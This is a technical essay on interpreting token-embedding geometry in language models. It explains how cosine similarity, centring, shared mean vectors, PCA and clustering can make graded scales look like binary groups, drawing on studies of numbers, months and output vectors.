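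An analyst who sorted these tokens by size could miss the grouping. The even numbers and the odd numbers from 0 to 10 both average 5, so a score that separates the two groups perfectly has zero correlation with size. In a cosine table sorted by size, the groups would form a chequerboard instead of two blocks.

This result comes from a single training run, and the groups differ in token frequency as well as parity. Each even number occurs about 1.8 times as often in the training sequences as each odd number, because an even number normally follows every plus sign. This difference in frequency could explain part of the separation.

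Models trained on ordinary text also separate even numbers from odd ones. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each a single token in the tokenizer they used. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, linear classifiers for a transformer with 300 million parameters scored 96 at telling even from odd and 85 at identifying the last digit. Classifiers for other models, with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, were near-perfect at both.

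Researchers often look for such groups by measuring how strongly the embeddings repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Fu and colleagues show that a strong repeating pattern is not enough. For a period of two, its strength is

(N/4) × |average even embedding − average odd embedding|²

where N is the number of tokens. The averages can differ even when the two groups overlap. On a plain number line from 0 to 999, the even numbers average 499 and the odd numbers 500, but no single cut separates them. Fu and colleagues found a striking case of this in an LSTM, an older kind of network, which they trained on the same text as the transformer. Its pattern with a period of ten was stronger than the transformer's, yet the classifier did no better than chance. The variation within each group was so large that it hid the differences between the groups.

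### A scale with a step in it

A graded scale can also contain an abrupt change. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether six language models, with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, represent numbers with abruptly different internal vectors where the numbers gain a digit, at 10 and at 100. For the boundary at 10, Cacioli placed the numbers 4 to 20 in sentences, averaged each number's vectors over four sentences, and calculated the cosine distances between the averages.

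Cacioli then compared two main predictions. The first was that the distance between two numbers depends only on the difference between their logarithms. The second added 1.0 to that distance for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary, and it fitted better in every model, at all the layers chosen for the main analysis. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best rank correlation with the measured distances rose from 0.921 to 0.940 for the boundary at 10, and from 0.442 to 0.676 for the boundary at 100. Near 10, a smooth scale therefore accounts for most of the ordering of the distances in this model, and the boundary adds a little.

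The jump was modest. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.42 to 2.29 times as long as the average step elsewhere, depending on the model. At 15, a control position where the number of digits doesn't change, the ratio was between 0.92 and 1.07. The second prediction exaggerates the jump, since it puts 9 and 10 more than ten times as far apart as their logarithms do. It can still fit better because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances.

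A scale would still be recognisable even with the largest of these jumps. Suppose t1 to t10 lie on a line, one unit apart except for a gap of 2.29 between t5 and t6. Their positions would have a correlation of 0.996 with the label, compared with at most 0.87 for two exact groups. The table compares this arrangement with the other spacings discussed above, each scaled so that the middle gap is 1.

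| Spacing of t1 to t10 | Gap t1–t2 | Gap t5–t6 | Gap t9–t10 | Correlation with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gaps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Ends stretched by the training loss | 1.77 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 0.997 |
| One wide gap in the middle | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.996 |
| Average values of ten quantiles of a bell curve | 2.82 | 1.00 | 2.82 | 0.988 |
| Logarithms of the labels | 3.80 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.952 |

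All five correlations are high, although the spacings have quite different causes.

### What decides the arrangement

The prediction task most clearly influences whether the embeddings form a line or groups. The transformer that compared items and the one that recalled even numbers both had a single layer and a small vocabulary. Comparing items required distinguishing every rank, and those embeddings formed a line, while recalling even numbers required parity and produced groups. Both models could learn these properties only from how the tokens were used, because nothing in the tokens themselves indicated size or parity.

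Training with yes/no labels can still produce a graded feature. In one experiment, small transformers learned to complete colour-mixing equations, such as red plus blue equals purple, with a vocabulary of 216 colours. During training, one penalty pulled the models' internal vectors towards a chosen direction, but only in equations labelled "red". A second penalty pushed all vectors away from that direction. Pure red ended up well aligned with the direction, reddish colours partly aligned, and most other colours nearly at right angles to it.

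Equations with pure red received the label only 8 per cent of the time, and equations with similar colours sometimes received it too. The average label therefore rose with redness, even though each label was yes or no. The mixing task also encouraged the model to place similar colours near one another. Even without the penalties, a linear probe could recover each colour's red, green and blue values, including for colours left out when fitting the probe. Alignment with the chosen direction followed a roughly S-shaped curve, between a step and a straight line.

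The written form of a token can create groups too. Wennberg and Henter plotted the embeddings of the numbers from zero to twenty, written both as digits and as words. Each form made a separate, elongated cluster, and the values generally increased in the same direction in both. The 42 embeddings thus contain both a binary feature, the written form, and a graded one, the value.

Cacioli argues that a change in format is also enough to explain the jumps at 10 and 100. Temperatures showed no jump at the boundary between cold and hot, around 22 degrees, where the number of digits stays the same. Invented words with a stated order showed only a slight jump. However, the Llama models still showed a jump at 10, even though their tokenizer encodes 9 and 10 as one token each. These models don't receive the two digits of 10 separately, so the jump must come from how the training text uses these numbers,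 not directly from their length.

Fu and colleagues altered their transformer's training text to test how the data influenced what it learned. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping the overall frequencies the same, the accuracy of classifiers for parity and the last digit fell to chance. When they limited each training sequence to at most two numbers, the groups by last digit became much weaker. The model therefore learned these groups partly from the words and other numbers that occur near each number. The repeating patterns remained after all the changes, because the frequencies of numbers in ordinary text have the same periods.

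The choice of tokens can also remove a distinction before training begins. Lee and colleagues give the example of potassium levels of 5.5 and 7.0 milliequivalents per litre. Both are above normal, but the second is more dangerous. With only ten quantiles, the two values are likely to share a token, and therefore an embedding. However, models with 100 quantiles did not consistently make better predictions than those with ten.

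### Embedding rows and hidden states

Cacioli's jumps come from hidden states, the vectors that a model computes in its deeper layers. A token's embedding row is the same in every text, but its hidden state also depends on the text before it. Hidden states exist even for numbers that have no row of their own, such as 10 in four of Cacioli's six models. Those models use more tokens for 10 than for 9, so their embedding matrices cannot contain a jump between the two numbers.

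In the two Llama models, both numbers have rows in the embedding matrix. Cacioli proposes that the embedding layer creates an initial separation, which later layers amplify. But the prediction with a jump did not fit better in the early or late layers of any of the six models, so any separation in Llama's rows must have been too weak for this method to detect.

A clearer pattern may also have less effect on the output. Cacioli pushed the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers, and measured how far this changed the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger. The change was 0.62 at layer 5 but only 0.02 at layer 16, where the jump between the two groups was clearer.

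The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* also come from hidden states. The model received each item on its own, so the hidden states for a single-token item were computed from that token's embedding row alone. The correlations with rank stayed roughly level from early to late layers, which suggests the rows already contain much of the order.

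That order is hard to classify as a line or as groups. The digits' correlation of about 0.81 is lower than two exact groups of five would give, and PC1, which separates "0" from the other digits, is close to a binary split. The paper also fitted linear probes to all the digits but one and used them to predict the rank of the digit left out. In some middle layers, these predictions were worse than guessing the average rank.

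The correlation for the months was only 0.41. The paper interprets this as a sign of a cycle, because December is next to January. Twelve months spaced evenly around a circle could produce any value from 0 to 0.79, including 0.41, depending on which direction PCA returned. Twelve unordered points could also reach 0.41 by chance. A plot of the months on two components would be better evidence of a circle than a low correlation on one.

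The probe directions for digits, months and words for size were nearly at right angles to one another, with cosines below 0.2 at every layer. This model therefore seems to have no general direction for "more". An analyst who finds a line for one kind of token still has to look separately for the order of another kind.

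## Why can cosine similarity turn a scale into two groups?

Cosine similarity compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. If centred embeddings lie along one line, they can point in only two directions, and only the length of a token's vector shows how far the token is from the centre of the scale. The cosine table then shows two perfect blocks, however evenly the tokens are spaced.

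Take the graded positions used earlier, from −4.5 for t1 to 4.5 for t10, with no remainders. After centring, each token's vector is s·v and its length is |s|, so the cosine between two tokens is

cos(i, j) = sᵢsⱼ / (|sᵢ| × |sⱼ|)

The cosine is +1 if the two positions have the same sign and −1 if they don't. For example, t1 and t5 are four steps apart and have a cosine of +1, while the neighbours t5 and t6 have a cosine of −1. A binary feature split after t5 gives exactly the same table, so these cosines can't show whether the model stores a binary feature or a graded one.

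Dot products keep the vectors' lengths, so the values in t1's row of the Gram matrix fall in equal steps of 4.5, from 20.25 for t1 with itself to −20.25 for t1 with t10. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, shows the scale even more directly, because it is 1 for every pair of neighbours and 9 for t1 and t10.

The break in the cosine table is at the average of the chosen tokens. If the positions followed the logarithms of the labels, the average would be 1.51, between log 4 (1.39) and log 5 (1.61), and the blocks would hold four and six tokens. If the analyst dropped t1 to t4 from the even scale, the break would move to between t7 and t8, which had a cosine of +1 before. With an odd number of evenly spaced tokens, the middle one is at zero and has no direction, so its cosines are undefined.

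The same problem occurs in brain imaging. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido and colleagues (2013) simulated brain responses to faces and houses with a correlation of 0.3. Subtracting the average response changed the correlation to −1, as it always does with two conditions. They attribute such negative correlations to the subtraction, though some researchers had interpreted them as opposing patterns of brain activity. The paper recommends using the original data in most cases, except when all the conditions are very similar, as the vectors in some embedding matrices are.

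### Remainders soften the step

Real tokens have remainders, which weaken the effect. Suppose an analyst could subtract the shared vector m exactly, and each token kept a remainder of length 2 at right angles to v and to all the other remainders. A token's length would then be √(s² + 4), and the cosine would be a product of two numbers:

cos(i, j) = uᵢ × uⱼ, where u = s/√(s² + 4)

The formula for u maps the scale onto an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. From t1 to t5, u is −0.91, −0.87, −0.78, −0.60 and −0.24, and the upper half mirrors these values. The cosine is now 0.79 for t1 and t2, 0.22 for t1 and t5, −0.06 for t5 and t6, and −0.84 for t1 and t10. The table shows a gradient again, but it is distorted. Between t5 and t6, u rises by 0.49, about ten times as much as between t1 and t2, although both steps are the same size in s.

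A binary feature with the same variance would put the groups at −2.87 and 2.87. With the same remainders, every cosine would be 0.67 within a group and −0.67 between groups. The tables for the two hypotheses therefore differ again, because the values within each block are uniform for the binary feature but fade towards the middle of the scale for the graded one. Irregular remainders can easily hide that difference in a table of ten tokens.

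The curve bends more when the remainders are short compared with the spread of the scale. As they get shorter, u gets closer to the sign of s and the blocks return, so the false groups are sharpest when the embeddings contain little besides the scale. With remainders of length 10, u is almost proportional to s, so the cosines are hardly distorted, but they are also tiny (0.14 for t1 and t2, and −0.17 for t1 and t10).

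In practice, the analyst doesn't know m, so they subtract the average of the ten tokens, which includes the average of their remainders. This lowers the cosine between t5 and t6 from −0.06 to −0.17. Even ten tokens with remainders and no feature would have cosines of −1/9, or about −0.11, after centring. The perfect scale without remainders has the same average cosine, because 20 of its pairs are at +1 and 25 are at −1. An average cosine near zero therefore doesn't show that the vectors lack a dominant direction. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in which randomly chosen words had cosines near zero although their vectors were far from evenly spread over all directions.

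The common procedure of centring vectors and then scaling them to equal length often does little harm. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) applies it to the output vectors of GPT-2 small, and compares each vector's dot product with one fixed vector before and after scaling. The two sets of products are strongly correlated when the vectors are centred first, but almost uncorrelated when they are not. The vectors cover a whole vocabulary, where no single direction accounts for most of the variation. The procedure is riskier with a few tokens of one kind, chosen because they differ mainly along one scale.

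### What happens if the shared vector stays in

Without centring, a scale can seem to disappear. If all ten tokens share a vector of length 10 at right angles to v and have no remainders, the cosine between t5 and t6 is 0.995, and even t1 and t10 have a cosine of 0.66. The table compares this case with the two above.

| Setting and measure | t1, t2 | t1, t5 | t5, t6 | t1, t10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
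| Line only: cosine | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Line only: dot product | 15.75 | 2.25 | −0.25 | −20.25 |
| Line only: distance | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| Remainders of length 2: cosine | 0.79 | 0.22 | −0.06 | −0.84 |
| Remainders of length 2: dot product | 15.75 | 2.25 | −0.25 | −20.25 |
| Remainders of length 2: distance | 3.00 | 4.90 | 3.00 | 9.43 |
| Shared vector of length 10: cosine | 0.996 | 0.93 | 0.995 | 0.66 |
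| Shared vector of length 10: dot product | 115.75 | 102.25 | 99.75 | 79.75 |
| Shared vector of length 10: distance | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 |

The shared vector adds 100 to every dot product, so the differences between them don't change. It doesn't affect distances, because it cancels when one token's vector is subtracted from another's. Remainders lengthen the distances, but the distance is still the same for both pairs of neighbours.

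The scale is still present in the angles. A token at position s makes an angle of arctan(s/10) with the shared vector, so neighbours are between 4.9 and 5.7 degrees apart all along the scale. These differences are hard to see because the cosine of such a small angle is very close to 1. If the shared vector is shortened to length 1, t5 and t6 are 53 degrees apart, but t1 and t2 are only 3.4 degrees apart. At length zero, the split into two blocks is complete. Removing most of the shared vector can therefore produce nearly the same false groups as removing all of it.

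GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters, is a well-known case of a long shared vector. In *Mech Interp Puzzle 1*, the 2023 predecessor of the puzzle about token length, Nanda plotted the cosines among 5,000 of its token embeddings. They averaged more than 0.9, compared with about 0.3 in GPT-2 small. Nanda explains that the average embedding is very long, so a typical token has a cosine of about 0.95 with it. If the remaining parts are at right angles, two tokens then have a cosine of about 0.95², or 0.90. The shared part is about three times as long as the part that distinguishes each token, so the high cosines don't show that the model hardly distinguishes its tokens. Nanda advises checking that the zero point is meaningful before using cosines or dot products, because both depend on it.

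GPT-Neo is an extreme case. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) measured average cosines of 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M, 0.13 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.06 in Gemma-3-1B, 0.05 in GPT-OSS-120B, 0.02 in Qwen3-32B and 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3. Shravan calls GPT-OSS-120B an outlier because its average vector has a length of 22, far more than in the other models. But the effect on cosines depends on how long the average vector is relative to the token vectors. An average cosine of 0.05 implies that it is only about 22 per cent as long as a typical token vector, so the token vectors in this model must be very long too.

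In hidden states, the shared vector can be much longer relative to the differences between tokens. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the distance from a token's average hidden state to the common centre in the last layer of GPT-2 is typically 0.3 times the distance from that centre to zero. At that ratio, most cosines between these averages would be near 0.9.

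*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) traces the shared vector to Adam, the training algorithm. At each prediction, training pushes the correct token's output vector towards the current hidden state and pushes every other token's vector away in proportion to that token's predicted probability. These pushes add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average vector where it started. Adam rescales the push on each token by the typical size of that token's past gradients. This size varies with token frequency, so the pushes no longer cancel and the average drifts.

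They tested this by giving all tokens the same rescaling. In models with 125 to 760 million parameters, the average vector was 0.63 to 0.82 times as long as a typical token vector under ordinary Adam, and 0.01 to 0.03 times as long under the modified version. The correlation between cosines and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.03–0.16 to 0.55–0.58. Their models used one matrix for input and output. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that the drift comes from the output side, so separate input matrices should drift less. The averages Shravan measured fit this, since DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B have separate matrices and the lowest values, but they are also among the largest models compared.

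Shravan centres the embeddings on the average of the whole vocabulary. In a study of ten number words, this would leave in whatever number words have in common, which acts as a shorter shared vector. The same ten tokens can therefore give a smooth gradient when centred on the vocabulary average and two blocks when centred on their own average.

### Equal predictions with different cosines

Two models can also make identical predictions but have different cosine similarities between their embeddings. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues start from the principle that a similarity measure shouldn't change if a model's outputs don't. Whether cosine similarity meets this standard depends on how the model uses the vectors.

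Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove that cosine similarity can fail completely. They study linear models of the kind used to recommend films, which learn one vector for each user and one for each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. These dot products all stay the same if you multiply one coordinate of every item vector by some number and divide the same coordinate of every user vector by it.

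Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (2, 1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0.

| Change to the item vectors | Item 1 | Item 2 | User | Predictions | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| First coordinate tripled | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (2/3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
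| Second coordinate tripled | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

The penalty for large values determines whether training selects one of these versions. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two matrices, every version is equally good and the cosines are arbitrary. When such a model has as many dimensions as items, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five groups. Three rescalings of a single trained model gave very different tables of item cosines.

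The same freedom could produce false groups without any centring. If we write the ten tokens as (10, s), with the shared vector in the first coordinate, and divide that coordinate by 100, the cosine between t5 and t6 changes from 0.995 to −0.92, while the cosine between t1 and t5 rises from 0.93 to 0.98. The spacing is more robust. Points on a straight line stay on a straight line after this rescaling, and the ratios of the gaps between them don't change, so an even scale stays even and two tight groups remain two tight groups.

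The cosines are unique, however, if the penalty applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately, as weight decay roughly does, because only rotations then remain free. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique values are the best measure of meaning. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but their proof covers only linear models. In a transformer, the normalisation steps described earlier prevent arbitrary rescaling of the embeddings.

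*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) demonstrates the effect in two small image classifiers. Cain transformed the vectors in the last hidden layer and applied the inverse to the next layer's weights, so the predictions stayed the same. The cosines changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other, and typically one or two of each image's ten nearest neighbours changed. But this hidden layer feeds only into a linear classifier, so no normalisation step limits the transformation.

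Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, also accepts the proof but attributes the problem to training rather than to the measure. He argues that the ambiguity disappears if training keeps every item vector at length one, because rescaling would then break the constraint. The argument holds for many items pointing in varied directions, but not for the two items above. Scaled to length one, (1, 1) and (1, −1) can become (3, 1)/√10 and (3, −1)/√10, which also have length one but a cosine of 0.8 instead of 0. Bouhsine also says that scaling vectors to length one after training does not help, because any distortion is already in their directions. Most language models train their token embeddings without this constraint, so the defence does not cover them.

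### Cosines between output vectors

Even normalisation leaves one ambiguity in a language model's output vectors, because adding the same vector to all of them does not change the model's probabilities. The model scores each token by the dot product of its output vector and the final hidden state, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The added vector changes every score by the same amount, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

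*What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026) proves that any two different output vectors can have a cosine of +1 or −1 in a model with exactly the same probabilities. An earlier working paper, *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026), gives the construction. For example, the vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a cosine of 0.8. Subtracting their midpoint, (0.75, 0.75), from all the output vectors leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes these two point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. A different shift makes one of them three times the other, with a cosine of +1.

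Centring fixes the shift, but the cosines still aren't a guide to the predictions. Nielsen gives a centred example with five tokens. Two of them, at (−0.9, 0.3) and (−0.9, −0.3), have a cosine of 0.8 but can never tie for the highest probability. When their scores are equal, a third token at (−1, 0) beats them both if a negative first coordinate raises the score, and other tokens beat them if it doesn't. Another pair has a cosine of only 0.3 and can tie.

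If the ten tokens' output vectors lie on a line, each token's score is its s multiplied by a number that depends on the text, plus a constant. A positive number ranks the tokens from t10 down to t1, and a negative one reverses the order. T5 and t6 are next to each other in both rankings, but their centred cosine is −1. A working model's output vectors can't lie exactly on a line, because t5 could then never be the most probable token, so they need remainders or a curve.

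Nielsen and Grivas show that the cosines between the differences of output vectors determine which rankings are possible. On the line, every difference between a higher token and a lower one points along v, so all these cosines are +1 and only two rankings are possible, apart from ties.

The two blocks can be real in a sigmoid classifier, such as Word2vec, which makes a separate yes/no decision about each label based on the sign of its score. The cosines between output vectors therefore determine which combinations of labels are possible. If the trained vectors were the ten centred positions, the classifier could accept t1 to t5 together or t6 to t10 together, but no other set. The vectors would still form an even scale, but the break at zero would matter because zero is the classifier's threshold. Centring the vectors after training would move the break away from that threshold.

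These results concern output vectors and extend to input rows only in special cases, such as GPT-Neo. GPT-Neo adds a vector for each position in the text to the token's embedding, so adding a vector to every token embedding and subtracting the same vector from every position vector would leave the sums unchanged. Nanda notes that the shared vector is therefore interchangeable with the average position vector. GPT-Neo could have had much lower cosines between its tokens and behaved the same.

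### Asking a clustering algorithm for two groups

Some analysts run a clustering algorithm on the embeddings to check the blocks they see in a cosine table. With k-means, a common choice, the analyst sets the number of groups in advance. The algorithm places that many centres, assigns each token to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats until nothing changes. The goal is to minimise the total squared distance between tokens and their centres.

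K-means returns two groups whenever the analyst asks for two, whether or not there is a gap between them. For the even scale, the best division is t1 to t5 and t6 to t10, with centres at −2.5 and 2.5. The squared distances to these centres add up to 20, compared with 82.5 around the overall average, so the two groups account for 76 per cent of the variance. Squaring the earlier correlation of 0.87 gives the same share. Three groups would account for 89 per cent, and four for 94 per cent.

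A score for the quality of the groups doesn't solve the problem. The silhouette score compares each token's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group, and runs from −1 to 1. For the even scale, it is 0.56 with two groups and 0.47 with three. An analyst who chose the number of groups by the highest score would pick two over three, and couldn't pick one because the score is undefined for a single group.

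Clustering by centred cosines is worse, because all the tokens on the same side of zero coincide and the silhouette score is a perfect 1, as it would be for a binary feature. Repeating the analysis on different halves of the coordinates would not reveal the error if each half contained the scale, since the same tokens would fall on the same side of zero each time.

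## Why can a principal component bend or crowd a scale?

PC1 scores can be unevenly spaced even when the tokens are evenly spaced on the scale. If tokens are more alike the closer they are on the scale, PC1 usually follows a wave that is steep in the middle and flat near the ends. The scores then crowd together at both ends and look more like two groups than they should. The wave can also turn back, so that the highest token scores lower than its neighbour.

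### From co-occurrence to embeddings

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these waves to the training text. Their proofs concern word embedding models such as Word2vec, which learn only from co-occurrence. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of the two words, the quantity that matters is

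M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

This value is 0 for two words that co-occur as often as chance predicts, and 1 for two that co-occur three times as often. It is close to the natural logarithm of the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence (log 3 is 1.10).

Training such a model approximately amounts to finding vectors whose dot products match the table M. The solution comes from the table's eigenvectors, the columns of Φ, and its eigenvalues Λ:

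W_iμ = Φ_iμ × √|Λ_μ|

Here W_iμ is the μ-th coordinate of word i's embedding. If M has no negative eigenvalues and the embeddings have enough dimensions, the dot products reproduce M exactly. The Gram matrix of t1 to t10 is then their block of M, and PCA returns the eigenvectors of the centred block.

Real text doesn't quite meet these conditions. On Wikipedia, M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and the dot products then follow a version of the table with all the eigenvalues made positive. Karkada and colleagues say this is why their theory usually gets the absolute size of the components wrong, although it predicts their relative sizes and wavelengths well.

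### Why the components are waves

The main assumption is that M_ij depends only on the distance between two words along a scale. For months and years, an exponential curve describes the decline well:

C(distance) = exp(−distance/σ)

The constant σ sets how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance along the scale. If ten tokens are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, σ = 1 is a distance of about five steps, where the co-occurrence value has fallen to 37 per cent of its maximum.

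With many tokens, the scores φ(x) along a component must satisfy

λφ(x) = ∫ exp(−|x − y|/σ) φ(y) dy

where the integral runs from −1 to 1. Each token's score is thus proportional to a weighted sum of all the scores, with the most weight on nearby tokens. Differentiating twice gives φ″ = −k²φ, where λ = 2σ/(1 + σ²k²). Sines and cosines solve this equation, and a straight line doesn't.

The ends of the scale determine k. At x = 1, all the other tokens lie to the left, so a small move to the right would reduce every weight at the same relative rate, 1/σ. This means that φ′(1) = −φ(1)/σ. For a sine wave, φ = sin(kx), the condition becomes tan k = −σk, and its smallest positive solution satisfies

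k = π − arctan(σk)

Centring doesn't affect this wave, because it already averages zero. The arctangent lies between 0 and π/2, so k lies between π/2 and π, and PC1 covers between half a wave and a full one. The larger components are the slower waves, because λ falls as k rises.

### Crowding at both ends

When the reach is very long, arctan(σk) approaches π/2 and PC1 approaches sin(πx/2). Its scores run from −1 to 1, so the outer two fifths of the range lie below −0.6 and above 0.6. A score exceeds 0.6 when x is greater than (2/π) × arcsin(0.6), or 0.41. As a result, 59 per cent of evenly spaced tokens score in the outer two fifths, compared with 40 per cent if the scores were evenly spaced too. The middle fifth contains only 13 per cent instead of 20.

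The correlation with the label hardly registers this. The average of x × sin(πx/2) is 4/π², and the variances of the label and the score are 1/3 and 1/2, so

r = (4/π²) / √(1/3 × 1/2) = 0.993

A shorter reach bends the scale more. At σ = 1, k is about 2.03, so PC1 peaks at x = 0.77 and then falls as x increases. The values below are calculated from the formula for many evenly spaced tokens, not measured.

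| Reach σ | k | PC1 peaks at x = | Score at the end, relative to the peak | Tokens in outer two fifths | Tokens in middle fifth | Correlation with label | PC1's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, for comparison | – | 1.00 | 100% | 40% | 20% | 1.000 | 100% |
| Very long | 1.57 | 1.00 | 100% | 59% | 13% | 0.993 | 61% |
| 2 | 1.84 | 0.86 | 96% | 65% | 11% | 0.985 | 52% |
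| 1 | 2.03 | 0.77 | 90% | 68% | 10% | 0.976 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 2.57 | 0.61 | 54% | 72% | 8% | 0.924 | 23% |

With only ten tokens and σ = 1, the same reasoning gives t6 to t10 scores of 0.20, 0.57, 0.85, 0.99 and 0.97, and t5 to t1 have the same scores with negative signs. So t9 lies slightly beyond t10, and t2 slightly beyond t1. Ordering the tokens by PC1 would swap both pairs, even though PC1's correlation with the label is 0.98.

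This pattern is the opposite of the stretched ends in the small transformers that learned to order neighbouring items. It might partly explain why the time-interval tokens in Renc and colleagues' health-record model lay closer together at the ends, but those tokens could also have had similar meanings for the model.

The crowding also makes a graded scale look more binary when an analyst splits it into two groups. Splitting the long-range wave in the middle accounts for 81 per cent of the variance of its scores, compared with 75 per cent for a long straight line. A histogram of the wave's scores has peaks at both ends, so a test for two peaks could detect them even though the scale has no division.

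### Nine yes/no features that look like one scale

We can see where the crowding comes from when the reach is very long. The exponential is then almost 1 − distance/σ, so the squared distance between two embeddings is proportional to the number of steps between the tokens. If neighbours are one unit apart, t1 and t10 are √9, or 3, units apart, rather than the 9 they would be on a straight line. By Pythagoras' theorem, this is the distance when the nine steps between them are all at right angles to one another.

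Nine binary features would produce exactly this arrangement. The first separates t1 from the other nine tokens, the second separates t1 and t2 from the other eight, and so on. Each feature has its own direction. PC1 combines them into these scores:

| t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 | t6 | t7 | t8 | t9 | t10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.99 | −0.89 | −0.71 | −0.45 | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

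PC1 gives the middle step the most weight because it separates five tokens from five, and the end steps the least because each separates one token from nine. In the full vectors, every neighbouring pair is one unit apart. Along PC1, t5 and t6 are 0.45 units apart, but t1 and t2 are only 0.14 apart. Adding PC2 restores some of the distance at the ends, putting t1 and t2 0.30 units apart.

The vectors contain a full order but no single direction in which the model stores a quantity by degree. PC1 still looks like a graded feature, because its scores take ten ordered positions and have a correlation of 0.994 with the label. The uneven spacing of these scores is not evidence either that the model treats the middle of the scale as a boundary.

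The other components also contain information about the label. Slower and faster waves can add up to approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series. For a very long reach, adding PC3 to PC1 raises the correlation from 0.993 to 0.999. Karkada and colleagues use this to explain why linear probes can recover years accurately from a few components. But when they trained probes on 60 years and tested them on others, the test error peaked once the number of components reached 60, the number of training years. With ten tokens, a probe would reach that peak after only a few components.

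### Months, years and states

The assumption that co-occurrence depends only on distance is strong, so Karkada and colleagues checked it on English Wikipedia. They counted how often the 25,000 most frequent words appeared within 16 words of each other in 3.37 million articles. The value of M for a pair of months, or a pair of years, depended mainly on the interval between them.

The embeddings had the predicted shapes. Months form a closed cycle, for which the theory predicts a sine and a cosine with equal variance, and together these make a circle. The years from 1700 to 2020 form an open scale, and their first two components made an open loop. The loop had kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that distance in time alone no longer determines co-occurrence. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components varied slowly across the two-dimensional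 map.

Hidden states in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B showed similar patterns for all three kinds of word. This is weaker evidence about token embeddings, because the researchers took the vectors from deeper layers after short prompts, such as "In the year" followed by a date. Gemma splits years into digits, so years that end in the same digits also had similar hidden states. For US states, PC1 reflected how the tokenizer splits names rather than geography. It separated two-token names, such as New York, from the others, and the researchers left it out of their comparison.

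The most informative experiment removed the direct evidence of the months' order. The researchers set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to its chance value, which made that block of M zero. They then built embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and their Gram matrix closely matched the original co-occurrences that the researchers had deleted. (They left "May" out when finding the components, because the word has another common meaning.)

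The order survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", so the two months have different co-occurrence patterns even if they never appear together. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas the deletion changes only 144 entries of the table. The effect depends on the embeddings having fewer dimensions than there are words, because with as many dimensions as words they could also have reproduced the emptied block.

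The experiment makes it hard to explain the geometry of t1 to t10 by how often those ten tokens occur together. Their order may come almost entirely from other words. The experiment also supports the idea that co-occurrence in general plays a causal role, but only in word embedding models, where the researchers control the whole table. For Gemma, the evidence is that the plots look similar.

### Horseshoes in older statistics

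Long before language models, archaeologists ordering finds by age, ecologists studying species along a gradient, and psychologists found that ordered data formed the same curve, a horseshoe, on the first two components. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) derives the shape mathematically. Multidimensional scaling places items on a map from a table of the distances between them, and it gives the same scores as PCA when those are ordinary straight-line distances.

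Their example was voting in the 2005 US House of Representatives. In their model, each legislator has a position from left to right, and each bill has a cut-point that divides supporters from opponents. If the cut-points are spread evenly, the proportion of bills on which two legislators disagree equals the distance between their positions. Every vote is a yes/no feature, as in the nine-feature example above, but together the votes describe a scale.

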